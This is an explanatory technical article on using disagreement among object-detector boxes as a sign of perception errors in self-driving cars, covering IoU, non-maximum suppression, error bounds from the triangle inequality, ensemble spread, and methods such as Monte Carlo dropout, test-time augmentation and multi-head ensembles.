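# Detector disagreement as a signal of perception uncertainty in autonomous driving

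## How a detector arrives at its boxes, and what disagreement means

Object detection means finding the objects in a sensor recording and marking the location and type of each. In a self-driving car, a neural network called the detector does this many times a second. It takes a camera image or a LiDAR point cloud (distance measurements from a laser scanner) and returns a list of boxes. Each box has a class, such as car or pedestrian, and a score between 0 and 1, which is the network's estimate of how likely the box is to contain an object. The software that plans the car's path uses this list.

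On the road, nobody checks a detector's boxes against the truth, so engineers look for signs of unreliability that the car can compute on board. One possible sign is disagreement among boxes for the same object. Most detectors produce several such boxes before reducing them to one, and a car may run more than one detector. If the boxes differ a lot, perhaps none of them deserves much trust.

### From one frame to a list of boxes

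A typical detector starts from a dense set of preset boxes, called anchors, spread over the whole camera frame. For every anchor it computes a shift, a rescaling, a score and a probability for each class. Riedlinger, Rottmann and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Based Quantification of Epistemic Uncertainty for Deep Object Detectors*, put the usual number of these raw boxes at 100,000 to a million. Most of them cover road, sky or walls, and a cluster of them covers each car in plain view.

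Two filters reduce the number of candidate boxes. One is a score threshold, which deletes every box that scores below a chosen value. That value depends heavily on the purpose. The speed tests in *GTR* (2026) keep anything above 0.001, up to 300 boxes per image, while *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) mentions evaluations that fix the threshold at 0.3 or 0.5. A very low threshold suits a benchmark. *DETRs Beat YOLOs on Real-time Object Detection* (2023) got the best accuracy figure for YOLOv8, a common detector, at 0.001, although filtering was slower. A car that brakes for every remaining box needs a higher threshold.

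The other filter, non-maximum suppression (NMS), removes duplicates, and for that it needs a measure of overlap. The standard measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose two boxes are each 100 pixels wide and 50 high, and one sits 20 pixels to the right of the other. They share 80 × 50 = 4,000 pixels and together cover 5,000 + 5,000 − 4,000 = 6,000, so their IoU is 4,000 / 6,000, or about 0.67. Identical boxes have an IoU of 1, and boxes that do not overlap have an IoU of 0.

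*A Comprehensive Review of YOLO Architectures in Computer Vision* (2023) gives the full NMS algorithm, which is a short loop. It sorts the boxes by score, moves the highest-scoring one to the final list, deletes every remaining box of the same class whose IoU with it reaches a threshold, and repeats with the boxes that are left. Riedlinger and colleagues use a threshold of 0.5 and call it widely accepted. In an invented example, a detector produces three candidate boxes for one car, all of the size above and on the same rows of the image. The car's true box runs from column 120 to column 220.

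| Box | Columns | Score | IoU with A | IoU with the true box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100–200 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| B | 110–210 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| C | 140–240 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.67 |

A has the highest score, so NMS keeps it and deletes B. NMS also keeps C, whose IoU with A is only 0.43, although it would have deleted C if B had still been there (their IoU is 0.54). The final list has two boxes for one car and lacks B, the best-placed of the three. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would remove C, but it would also remove the box of a second car parked close behind the first.

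Some detectors do not use NMS. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that most detectors built on convolutional networks still rely on it, but that YOLO26 trains a branch to give a single box per object. Detectors based on the transformer architecture avoid duplicates by a similar one-to-one matching in training. Because these detectors have no NMS step, they have no NMS-deleted boxes from which to measure disagreement.

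### When a box counts as wrong

A detector can make four kinds of error that matter in driving. A false positive is a box that does not match any real object well enough. A missed object is a real object for which the detector reports no adequate box. The other two errors are a box in the wrong place and a box with the wrong class. Riedlinger and colleagues expect false positives to make a vehicle inoperable, because it reacts to things that do not exist. They expect missed objects to endanger pedestrians, cyclists and passengers. Placement errors vary in degree. For example, a box that cuts off the near corner of a parked lorry shows the planner more free space than there is.

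Evaluation scripts usually count only two kinds of error, false positives and missed objects. A box that is far enough out of place, or has the wrong class, adds one to each count, because it matches no object and the object it should have matched is left without a box.

How much a box must overlap the human label to count as correct is a convention. KITTI, a widely used collection of street images with 80,256 labelled objects, requires 70% overlap for cars and 50% for pedestrians and cyclists (*Object Detection Evaluation 2012*). Waymo's *2D Detection* challenge uses the same thresholds. *MetaDetect* (Schubert, Kahl and Rottmann, 2020), which presents a method for predicting errors from box statistics, uses 50% for every class, even on KITTI images. Box A in the table is therefore a correct detection under *MetaDetect*'s threshold, but under KITTI's it is a false positive and the car is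 a missed object, even though the network had produced an acceptable box and discarded it. Any figure for how well an alarm finds errors depends on which threshold is used.

The labels are imperfect. *Inferring Spatial Uncertainty in Object Detection* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2020) traces ambiguity in them to annotation mistakes and sensor noise. KITTI's organisers note that people failed to recognise about 2% of the boxes in the hardest category. Schubert and colleagues found predicted boxes that had an IoU of exactly 0 with the labels but sat on real, unlabelled objects of the right class. An alarm that doesn't flag such a box is correct, but the evaluation counts this as a missed error.

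The mix of errors also changes with conditions. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes an experiment by Oksuz and colleagues, who trained a detector on one driving dataset, tested it on another, and found that at its working threshold its errors were mostly missed objects. Missed objects are hard for any monitor to catch because the final list contains no box to check.

### Why the score is not enough

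The score looks like a ready-made warning signal: a low score should mean a doubtful box. For the YOLO family of detectors *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives it as a product:

score = P(class | object) × P(object) × IoU(predicted box, true box)

The last factor depends on the true box, which is available only in training. On the road, the network has to estimate this factor from the same pixels it used to place the box, so whatever made it misplace the box can also make the score wrong. Schubert and colleagues show KITTI examples in which boxes had high scores but much lower real overlap.

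Calibration determines how far a detector's scores can be taken at face value. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) calls a detector calibrated if its boxes with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80% of the time. Riedlinger and colleagues checked the calibration of the detector YOLOv3 by sorting its boxes into ten score ranges and comparing the scores in each range with the share of boxes that were correct. On KITTI, the gap averaged 0.227 and reached 0.348 in the worst range. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, it averaged only 0.041. So the same design can be nearly calibrated on one kind of image and poorly calibrated on another.

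The bias can also be downward. *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture* (2026) studied detectors that search for objects named in a text prompt and found, across 56,630 boxes, that scores were too low for small, medium and large objects. Large objects were also overrepresented at the top of the ranking, regardless of how well their boxes fit.

Fitting a curve from the raw score to the observed share of correct boxes can repair a detector's calibration, but it does not move the boxes. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* reports that Kuzucu and colleagues improved calibration in artificial fog with such a curve, yet the fog still degraded the placement of the boxes. Rescaling also cannot separate a correct box from an incorrect one if both had the same raw score. That requires more information, which disagreement between detectors may provide.

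### Four forms of disagreement, and where to read them

Disagreement means any measured difference among boxes meant for the same object. The boxes can differ in position, like A and B in the table, which are ten pixels apart. They can differ in size, as when one box on a lorry includes the trailer and another covers only the cab. They can also differ in class, as when one box is labelled a cyclist and another a pedestrian. Both of these may reach the final list, because NMS usually compares only boxes of the same class.

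The fourth form is disagreement about existence, in which one detector returns a box and another returns none. Measuring it requires a score for the missing box. *Leveraging Multi-Rater Annotations to Calibrate Object Detectors in Microscopy Imaging* (2026) uses 0, so if three of five models give a cell a score of 0.9 and the other two return no box, the average is 0.54 instead of 0.9.

In practice, a disagreement about where an object is can be counted as a disagreement about whether it exists. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a LiDAR detector over the same scenes and sorted 187,544 labelled objects by which detectors had found them: both, only the camera, only the LiDAR, or neither. Exactly one of the two found 31.0% of the objects. A detector counted as finding an object only if its box had an IoU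 above 0.3 with the label, seen from above, so an object counts as camera-only even if the LiDAR detector returned a box for it but placed it too far from the label. This sorting also requires human labels. A car in traffic has only the detectors' boxes, and comparing them can't reveal an object for which neither detector returned a box.

A monitor, meaning a component that watches perception while the car drives and raises an alarm, can read disagreement in three places:

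- Within one network, it compares the box that NMS keeps with the candidates that NMS deletes.
- Across repeated runs, it compares the boxes that one network gives for the same frame when parts of the network switch off at random each time.
- Across detectors or sensors, it compares the boxes of separately trained networks, which may share a camera or may use a camera and a LiDAR.

Some spread among the boxes from one network is normal, because detectors that rely on NMS learn to produce several boxes per object. Schubert and colleagues expect a box to be more likely correct when NMS deletes many of its neighbours. The differences among those neighbours, rather than their number, might signal trouble.

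### Uncertainty from the data and from the model

Boxes can diverge for two different reasons. The first is that several boxes may fit the sensor data about equally well, as when a car 80 metres away returns only a handful of laser points or a pedestrian behind a van shows only a shoulder. Researchers call this aleatoric or data uncertainty. *Capturing Object Detection Uncertainty in Multi-Layer Grid Maps* (2019) compared fully visible vehicles with distant or partly hidden ones and reports that, in one LiDAR vehicle detector, this uncertainty varied with the number of measurements per object.

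Uncertainty can also come from gaps in the network's training, even when the sensor data are good. This is called epistemic or model uncertainty. *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Feng, Harakeh and colleagues, 2020) mentions the motorised tricycle, which is common in Asian cities but very rare in Western Europe. A network that was never trained on one has no firm basis for its box, however sharp the image. Training on more tricycles reduces this uncertainty, but more training data can't make up for a lack of laser points on a distant car.

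The distinction matters when building an alarm because different methods detect different kinds of uncertainty. Feng and colleagues classify repeated runs and ensembles (several models run on the same input) as measures of model uncertainty, and a network that outputs its own error bars in a single run as a measure of data uncertainty. The distinction also affects how the car should respond. If the detector is uncertain only because the car ahead is far away, driving closer will probably resolve the uncertainty, but it may not help if the object is unlike anything in the training set. The size of a disagreement alone does not show which kind of uncertainty is present.

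### Detection rate, false-alarm rate and AUROC

Suppose a monitor uses disagreement to assign an alarm value to every reported box and raises an alarm when that value exceeds a threshold. The detection rate is the share of wrong boxes that trigger an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct boxes that do. If the monitor flags 80 of 100 wrong boxes and 90 of 900 correct ones, its detection rate is 80% and its false-alarm rate is 10%. Even with these rates, more than half of its 170 alarms are false, because correct boxes are much more common than wrong ones.

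Lowering the threshold raises both rates. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes this trade-off over all thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher alarm value than a randomly chosen correct detection. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

AUROC measures only ranking, and a score can rank boxes well while being badly calibrated. Riedlinger and colleagues found that the plain score of YOLOv3 reached an AUROC of 0.965 on KITTI, where it was badly calibrated, but only 0.838 on COCO, where it was calibrated rather well. AUROC also depends on which boxes are counted. Schubert and colleagues, using the same type of detector on KITTI, got 0.960 for the score when they included every box scoring at least 0.1, and 0.918 when they started at 0.5. Low-scoring boxes are mostly easy to recognise as wrong, so including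 them raises the AUROC of any alarm. Either way, the plain score is already a strong baseline, and a disagreement signal is worth building only if it adds something to it.

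## What disagreement can and cannot prove about error

If two detectors put different boxes on the same car, at least one of the boxes is not exactly right. That alone is of little use, because nearly every box is off by a pixel or two. An engineer needs to know how far apart two boxes must be to prove an error that matters, and what can be concluded when they agree.

### A bound from overlap alone

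Paul Jaccard introduced IoU in 1901 to measure plant diversity, according to *On the Triangle Inequality for the Jaccard Distance in Arbitrary Lattices* (2026). Mathematicians call 1 − IoU the Jaccard distance. It obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between boxes A and B is never greater than the distance from A to a third box T plus the distance from T to B. *A note on the triangle inequality for the Jaccard distance* (Kosub, 2016) gives a short proof that works for both areas and volumes, so it covers image boxes and the three-dimensional boxes of a LiDAR detector.

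Let A and B be two boxes meant for one object, and let T be the object's true box. The triangle inequality then rearranges to

IoU(A, T) + IoU(B, T) ≤ 1 + IoU(A, B)

Two numbers cannot both exceed half their sum, so at least one of the boxes has an IoU with the truth of at most

(1 + IoU(A, B)) / 2

A monitor can compute this value on the road because it does not depend on T. Suppose a box counts as correct if its IoU with the truth is at least t. If both boxes were correct, the left side of the inequality would be at least 2t, so the mutual IoU of A and B would be at least 2t − 1. A lower mutual IoU therefore proves that at least one of the boxes is incorrect. The last column of the table shows how far sideways one box must be shifted from the other for this to happen, if both are 100 pixels wide, equally tall and at the same height in the image.

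| Required IoU with the true box | Mutual IoU that proves a failure | Sideways offset needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | below 0.8 | more than 11 pixels |
| 0.7 | below 0.4 | more than 43 pixels |
| 0.5 | none | no offset is enough |

Under KITTI's 0.7 threshold for cars, two boxes must be offset by almost half a car's width before their disagreement proves that at least one is wrong. Under a 0.5 threshold, lack of overlap alone never proves an error. Suppose a lorry fills columns 100 to 300, and one detector boxes only the cab (100–200) while another boxes only the trailer (200–300). The boxes do not overlap, but each has an IoU of exactly 0.5 with the true box, so both count as correct.

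The lorry also shows why nobody can tighten the bound without knowing more about the object. The sum of the two IoUs is highest when the true box is the union of A and B. For boxes A and C from the earlier example, the bound allows both IoUs to reach 0.71, but both were only 0.67, so both boxes failed KITTI's test. Both would have passed if the car had filled their union, columns 100 to 240, and a monitor that receives only A and C cannot distinguish that case from the actual one.

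Comparing the box NMS keeps with the candidates it deletes cannot prove an error this way at the usual NMS threshold of 0.5. NMS deletes only boxes whose IoU with the kept box is at least 0.5, whereas proving that at least one of two boxes fails the 0.7 threshold requires an IoU below 0.4 between them. Two deleted boxes may overlap less with each other than with the kept box. Differences among candidates may still correlate with errors, but an engineer has to test that on labelled images. The geometric proof is more relevant to separate detectors, whose boxes can be any distance apart.

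Disagreement between detectors doesn't identify which box is wrong. Suppose detectors B and C produce nearly the same box, and detector A's box is far from both. Then either A is wrong or B and C both are. Trusting the majority is reasonable if the detectors tend to make different mistakes, but the agreement between B and C is weaker evidence if they were trained on the same images.

By the same inequality, the IoUs of A and B with the truth can differ by at most 1 − IoU(A, B). If the two boxes have a mutual IoU of 0.95, their IoUs with the truth are within 0.05 of each other, but they could be 0.90 and 0.88 or 0.20 and 0.18. If an engineer has separate evidence that A's IoU with the truth is at least 0.90, then B's must be at least 0.85. Without such evidence, the two boxes could match just as closely on a shadow as on a car.

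All of this assumes that boxes A and B are detections of the same object. Boxes around two cars parked close together also have an IoU below 0.4, so the proof applies in exactly the cases where that assumption is most doubtful.

### Spread is a floor under the error

A similar result holds for single numbers, such as the column of a car's left edge, and it is an equation instead of a bound. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived it for several networks that estimate the same quantity. Call one network's estimate V, the average of all the estimates M, and the true value t. Each network's error splits into two parts:

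V − t = (V − M) + (M − t)

Squaring both sides and averaging over the networks removes the cross term, because deviations from an average sum to zero. What remains is the ambiguity decomposition:

squared error of the average = mean squared error of the members − spread

Here the members are the individual networks, and the spread is the mean of (V − M)², which Krogh and Vedelsby call the ambiguity. A monitor can compute the spread without knowing t. Suppose the true edge is at pixel 100 and two sets of three networks estimate its position.

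| Estimates | Mean squared error of the members | Spread | Squared error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104, 106, 108 | 38.67 | 2.67 | 36 |
| 96, 100, 110 | 38.67 | 34.67 | 4 |

The detectors are equally bad in both sets. In the first set they all err to the right, so the average edge is 6 pixels off. In the second they err in different directions, so averaging cancels most of the error and leaves the edge only 2 pixels off. An alarm based on spread would flag the second set and pass the first. If the car uses the average box, that alarm flags the more accurate result and misses the less accurate one. If the car uses one detector and runs the others only as checks, only the error of the detector in use matters, and in the second set that could be 0, 4 or 10 pixels.

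The members' mean squared error equals their spread plus the squared error of their average. The second term cannot be negative, so the mean squared error is never smaller than the spread. A spread of 34.67 therefore guarantees a root-mean-square error of at least 5.9 pixels, close to the actual 6.2. A spread of 2.67 guarantees an error of only 1.6 pixels or more, although the actual error is also 6.2. If two estimates are 20 pixels apart, at least one is off by 10 pixels or more.

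The spread sets no corresponding upper limit on error. If the first three estimates move another 50 pixels to the right, to 154, 156 and 158, the spread is still 2.67, but the average is now 56 pixels off. Spread depends only on the differences between estimates, so an error they all share cancels out. Krogh and Vedelsby state that low ambiguity does not necessarily mean low error, and that strongly biased networks agree even on inputs unlike their training data. In a car, a misaligned camera would displace the boxes of every network that uses it, and comparing those boxes would not reveal the shift.

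Krogh and Vedelsby also trained five small networks on noiseless examples of a square wave, a function that jumps between two values, and found a strong but imperfect correlation between spread and error. In another experiment, they selected each new training example by taking the input on which the networks disagreed most out of 800 random ones. Networks trained this way generalised significantly better than networks given random examples. High spread therefore helped identify useful training inputs, at least on a problem with a single input variable, which is far simpler than interpreting a street scene.

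The equation requires weights that are not negative and sum to one, which matters if the software weights each box by its score when averaging. It also applies only to squared error. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) extends the decomposition to any error measure whose expected value splits into bias (systematic error) and variance (error that changes from one training run to the next). For IoU, the triangle inequality supplies a looser counterpart. Applying it to every pair in a group of boxes and adding up the results gives

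mean IoU with the truth ≤ (1 + mean mutual IoU) / 2

so widely scattered boxes must be poor on average, however many there are.

### When disagreement equals the error rate

Disagreement puts a lower bound on error, but a safety case usually needs an estimate of the error itself. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement*, found a setting where disagreement provides that estimate. They studied image classifiers, which assign one label to a whole picture and draw no boxes.

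Suppose two classifiers each mislabel 10% of a set of pictures. They never disagree if they give the same wrong labels to the same pictures, and they disagree on 20% of the set if they mislabel entirely different pictures. The disagreement rate can therefore be anything from zero to twice the error rate. Jiang and colleagues trained many pairs of networks of the same design and found disagreement rates close to the error rate. The table gives their averages over 100 networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes.

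| What differed between the networks | Error rate | Disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% |
| Training pictures only | 34.1% | 35.4% |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% |
| Order of the training pictures only | 33.5% | 30.2% |

When the networks trained on the same images, disagreement underestimated the error by about three percentage points. A warning signal that underestimates error is more dangerous than one that overestimates it, and detectors in the same car may well share training data.

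Jiang and colleagues explain the near-equality of disagreement and error rates by calibration. Among pictures that 80% of networks trained in this way would label "car" and 20% "van", two networks picked at random disagree with probability 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. If the ensemble is calibrated, 80% of these pictures show cars and 20% show vans, so a randomly picked network is wrong with the same probability, 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. If only 60% show cars and the rest show vans, the error rate rises to 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.44, but the disagreement rate stays at 0.32.

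Jiang and colleagues prove this equality for any number of classes. They also prove that the gap between the disagreement rate and the error rate cannot exceed a particular measure of calibration error. The theorem concerns averages over training runs and a whole collection of pictures. Many individual pictures have more disagreement than error and many have less, but these differences cancel in the average. So even in the best case, this method could estimate the error rate over a day of driving but could not determine whether the label on the vehicle ahead is right.

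Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that calibration gets worse where it is most needed. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on the CIFAR-10 test set and on CINIC-10, which adds images of the same classes from another source. On both, calibration error grew as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, and it was higher overall on CINIC-10. They found the same pattern on two other datasets.

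Kirsch and Gal also object that the method is circular. Checking calibration on new data requires labels, and anyone who has those labels can count the errors directly. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge this but think calibration may be a safe assumption when the new pictures resemble the training pictures. Kirsch and Gal also show that the expected disagreement rate equals the error rate implied by the ensemble's own probabilities. Like a detector's score, it is a model's estimate of its own reliability, so it can be wrong for similar reasons.

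These objections undermine the explanation more than the observed link between disagreement and error. Kirsch and Gal themselves found that error rose almost linearly with disagreement, apart from a constant offset. *ODP-Bench* (2025), which compares methods for predicting performance on unfamiliar data, found that agreement among models ranked performance well even where calibration was poor. The rank correlation was 0.926 on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other renditions of objects, and 0.979 on RxRx1, a set of cell images where calibration was much worse. Disagreement might therefore show that perception is doing worse tonight than last night without giving a reliable error rate for either night.

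How well the equality holds when conditions change seems to depend on the change. Jiang and colleagues tested networks on photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches after training them on only one of the four. For networks pretrained on a large general collection, the equality held approximately in all but three combinations, two of which went from photographs to cartoons or sketches. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports that, over 1,000 training runs, networks differed little in real quality on familiar kinds of pictures but did differ on shifted ones. One pair's disagreement on unfamiliar data may therefore be a poor guide to the average.

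Such estimates also tend to be optimistic. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (2023) reports that methods for estimating accuracy without labels often overstate it substantially, and by more when the true error is higher. The paper instead proposes an upper limit on error. It starts from the classifier's error on labelled old data, then searches for a rival classifier that agrees with it on the old data and disagrees as much as possible on the new. The limit holds if the classifier's error rises from the old data to the new by no more than its disagreement with the worst possible rival does. *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) points out that if the search misses this rival, the limit comes out too low and the true error can exceed it.

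### Why the result does not carry over to boxes

Jiang and colleagues' theorem applies to classifiers, which give each picture one answer from a fixed list, so two classifiers either agree or disagree on a picture. It doesn't cover detectors, which also decide how many objects there are and where they are, and whose boxes can differ by degrees.

Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative Consensus Score*, offer a simplified argument for boxes. They run one detector on several slightly altered copies of an image, for example with different brightness or blur. Assume that the image contains one object and that the detector, independently in each copy, either returns a perfect box with probability p or returns nothing. Two copies agree if both contain the box or neither does, so the expected agreement is

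p² + (1 − p)²

If a detector finds an object with probability p on each of two independent attempts, the two results agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 0.82 for p = 0.9 and also for p = 0.1, because a detector that nearly always misses the object gives consistent results too. Agreement rises with correctness only when p is above one half, and p may well be lower than that for a distant or half-hidden pedestrian. Manoharan and colleagues present the formula as intuition only, since it leaves out misplaced boxes, scenes with several objects and wrong classes. Their working score gives two empty results zero agreement, which avoids rewarding consistent misses. The assumption of independence is also doubtful, because changing an image's brightness does not reveal a pedestrian hidden behind a van.

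With real detectors, agreement can even be a sign of error. In *Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability*, Yoo, Kwon and colleagues (2025) compared the boxes that survive non-maximum suppression with the candidates that overlap them. Among low-scoring boxes, close agreement was associated with lower mAP (mean average precision, the standard accuracy measure for detectors). They suggest that the network was repeatedly placing boxes where there was no object. Among high-scoring boxes, overlapping candidates that also scored high were associated with higher mAP. A monitor that treated all agreement as a sign of accuracy would therefore misjudge the low-scoring boxes.

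Yoo and colleagues therefore fit a regression on labelled image sets to learn how these measurements relate to accuracy, then use it to predict mAP for a set without labels. For vehicles, the predictions missed the true value by about 4.6 percentage points on average, and in a separate test the error grew with the severity of artificial fog, noise and similar damage. *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments* (2024) uses the same approach, fitting its regression on 450 labelled sets made from nine image collections and testing it on a tenth. Both methods predict mAP for a whole set of images but do not identify which boxes are wrong.

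### Assumptions an engineer has to check

Engineers can check some of the assumptions behind a disagreement signal from the system's design alone, but they need labelled recordings from the roads where the car will drive to check the others.

- The paired boxes belong to the same object. Labelling a sample of pairs with low mutual IoU shows how many of the apparent disagreements are really two neighbouring objects.
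- The alarm concerns the box that the planner uses. If the car averages its boxes, the engineer should measure the error of the average. If it uses one detector, the mean error of all of them is the wrong target.
- The compared networks do not fail together too often. An inventory of shared cameras, training images and labels gives a first idea of the risk, but measuring it takes labelled frames in which the boxes agree or there are no boxes at all. Reviewing only the frames that triggered an alarm will never uncover a shared error.
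- The link between disagreement and error holds in each condition the car will meet. An engineer who fitted it on dry daytime roads needs fresh labels to know whether it still holds at night or in fog.

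## Choosing where the several boxes come from

Comparing boxes reveals only the errors that differ between them, so the choice of boxes determines which errors a monitor can find. Candidate boxes from a single detector run share one network, one image and almost all of the computation, whereas boxes from a camera detector and a LiDAR detector share little except the scene. Boxes that have less in common usually take more computing time or training to produce.

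### Candidates from a single run

The easiest boxes to compare are the candidates that NMS would delete. Le and colleagues proposed comparing them in 2018, in a method that later papers call anchor redundancy or output redundancy. *Aleatoric Uncertainty with Test-Time Augmentation for Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Magalhães, 2022) describes the method as replacing NMS with grouping. Boxes that overlap strongly form one cluster per object, and the software computes the mean and variance of their coordinates and class scores. The method needs one run of the network and a small change to the post-processing code, but no retraining.

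In the earlier example, boxes A and B form a cluster at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and C stays outside. The left edges of A and B are at columns 100 and 110, so the cluster's mean estimate of the car's left edge is 105, with a standard deviation of 5 pixels. The true edge is at 120, three standard deviations away.

*BayesOD* (Harakeh, Smart and Waslander, 2019) tested how well such estimates separate correct boxes from incorrect ones. Its measure, the minimum uncertainty error, is the average, at the best possible alarm threshold, of the share of correct boxes that the alarm rejects and the share of incorrect boxes that it accepts. A perfect alarm scores 0% and guessing scores 50%. On Berkeley Deep Drive (BDD), a large collection of road scenes, anchor redundancy scored 48.6% with its box uncertainty (the spread in position), barely better than guessing, and 35.6% with its class uncertainty.

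BayesOD, their own method, scored 34.4% and 24.9%. Its network outputs error bars for every candidate, and the software then merges all the candidates in a cluster instead of keeping only the best. For a single coordinate, the merged variance is

merged variance = 1 / (1/v₁ + 1/v₂ + … + 1/vₘ)

where v₁ to vₘ are the variances that the network predicts for the m candidates. To find out whether the extra candidates matter, Harakeh and colleagues went back to ordinary NMS and left the rest of the system unchanged. On COCO, the box score worsened from 30.2% to 43.2%, while the class score hardly moved.

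They use the same reasoning to explain why an older approach does badly, scoring 47.6% on BDD. It runs a network several times and compares only the final boxes. By that stage NMS has removed most of the redundant boxes in every run, so the comparison covers only the boxes it kept.

None of this makes spread among candidates a good warning sign. BayesOD's formula for the merged variance has no term for the distance between boxes. If two candidates each have a variance of 16 square pixels for the left edge, the merged variance is 8 whether the edges are 2 pixels apart or 40. The merged variance shrinks as more candidates join the cluster, so BayesOD in effect assigns less uncertainty to a box that has many confident neighbours. That fits Schubert and colleagues' expectation about boxes with many deleted neighbours. The formula also treats the candidates as independent measurements, although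 one network computed them all from the same pixels.

Candidate boxes from one run of the detector can show that an object's outline or class is ambiguous, but they are unlikely to reveal a mistake in the image features from which they are all computed. *MetaDetect* uses the same candidates but trains a second model on statistics about them.

### Repeated runs with neurons switched off

Dropout switches off random neurons during training to keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. Engineers normally disable it after training, but Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani developed for image classification and regression, leaves it on. The network processes the same frame several times with different neurons off, and the variance of its outputs serves as the uncertainty estimate. Magalhães credits Miller and colleagues with first using the method in object detection.

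A network that already has dropout layers needs no retraining, but it must run once per sample. Harakeh and colleagues found that methods with ten runs were about four times slower than methods with one.

Their results give little reason to run the network several times with dropout. When BayesOD used dropout without the network's own error bars, its box score on COCO worsened from 30.2% to 35.9%. When it ran once without dropout, the score improved slightly, from 30.2% to 29.0%. They conclude that Monte Carlo dropout may be a poor way to estimate model uncertainty in detectors, though other methods might work better. Dropout may also harm the detections themselves. With a network trained on BDD and tested on KITTI, BayesOD's mAP was about 1.5 percentage points below that of the single-run methods, and the other methods with dropout showed a similar loss.

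Every dropout run uses a subset of the same trained weights. If the training data led the network to miss motorised tricycles, switching off a few neurons probably won't make it detect one.

### Repeated runs on altered images

An engineer can also keep the network fixed and change its input. Magalhães varies the contrast, brightness, gamma or blur of the whole image, runs the detector YOLOv5 on each version and pools the boxes before clustering them. These changes don't move any objects in the image, so the boxes remain comparable. The thesis reports better estimates of both position and class uncertainty than with Monte Carlo dropout or anchor redundancy.

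Sahu, Sural and colleagues (2025), in *ObjectTransforms for Uncertainty Quantification and Reduction in Vision-Based Perception for Autonomous Vehicles*, alter only the objects. Their premise is that a reliable detector should find a car whatever its colour. While the car drives, the method works as follows:

1. The detector, a large version of YOLOv8, processes the original image.
2. The software changes the hue, saturation or brightness of the detected objects and leaves their surroundings as they were.
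3. The detector processes each altered image.
4. For each object, the software computes the variance of the score across the versions, and the variances of the box's centre coordinates, width and height.
5. It averages the four box variances and combines the result with the score variance: U = 0.25 × box variance + 0.75 × score variance.
6. It discards the box if U is above a threshold.

On 1,484 test images from the driving dataset nuImages, false positives were less stable than correct boxes in every respect. Their scores had on average 4 times the variance, and their heights had 11 times. The table shows what the filter did with the detections.

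| Minimum score | Maximum U | Correct boxes | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | no filter | 3,349 | 938 |
| 0.25 | 0.146 | 3,186 | 640 |
| 0.01 | no filter | 4,818 | 1,864 |
| 0.01 | 0.146 | 3,719 | 685 |
| 0.01 | 0.19 | 4,156 | 908 |

At a minimum score of 0.25, the filter removed 32% of the false positives and 5% of the correct boxes. In the last row, the system accepted very low scores and then filtered for stability, which gave 807 more correct boxes than the first row and 30 fewer false positives. A score threshold alone could not do this, because any value low enough to give 4,156 correct boxes would let through at least 938 false positives. The system can therefore recover some missed objects, as long as the detector gave them at least a low-scoring box.

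These figures are probably optimistic because Sahu and colleagues appear to have chosen the weights 0.25 and 0.75 by searching on the test images, although they recommend a separate calibration set for practical use. The scale of U is also unclear. Their published averages imply a U of about 0.02 for a typical false positive, far below the threshold of 0.146, so the filter seems to use values on a different scale.

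The inference step needs no retraining, but it ran at only 5 frames per second on an Nvidia L4 graphics card. A car at 50 km/h travels almost 3 metres between frames at that rate. Sahu and colleagues expect smaller versions of YOLOv8 to be much faster. The method can't recolour an object the detector didn't box, and it may well accept a person on a billboard as real, because the image looks like a person in any colour.

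### Several trained copies, or several heads

A deep ensemble consists of several networks of the same design, each trained from different random starting weights and with the training data in a different order. The monitor compares their boxes for the same frame. Training, memory and computation all grow with the number of networks. Magalhães reports that Miller and colleagues found ensembles gave better uncertainty estimates in object detection than Monte Carlo dropout.

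In *BEA*, Qutub, Kose and colleagues (2022) propose a version that needs less computation, the Budding Ensemble Architecture. Most of a detector's layers form the backbone, which turns the image into features, and the last layers form the head, which turns the features into boxes. Their network has one backbone and two heads.

Copying the head is not enough, because with ordinary training the two heads learned much the same thing and confidently agreed on correct and incorrect predictions alike. Qutub and colleagues therefore added two penalties to the training so that the heads would learn to agree on objects and disagree on background. The first penalty applies where there is an object and grows with the difference between the heads' outputs, while the second applies where there is none and is inversely proportional to that difference.

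That should help expose false positives, since these are boxes on background. It may help less with misplaced boxes on real objects, because training pushes the heads to agree there. Both heads also receive the same features, so neither can correct an error in the backbone.

On KITTI, the budding version of YOLOv3 had an uncertainty error of 4.6%, compared with 12.0% for the plain detector and 9.0% for an ensemble of five. This comparison used each system's score as the alarm, not disagreement. The ensemble's members all started from weights trained on COCO, which may have made them more alike.

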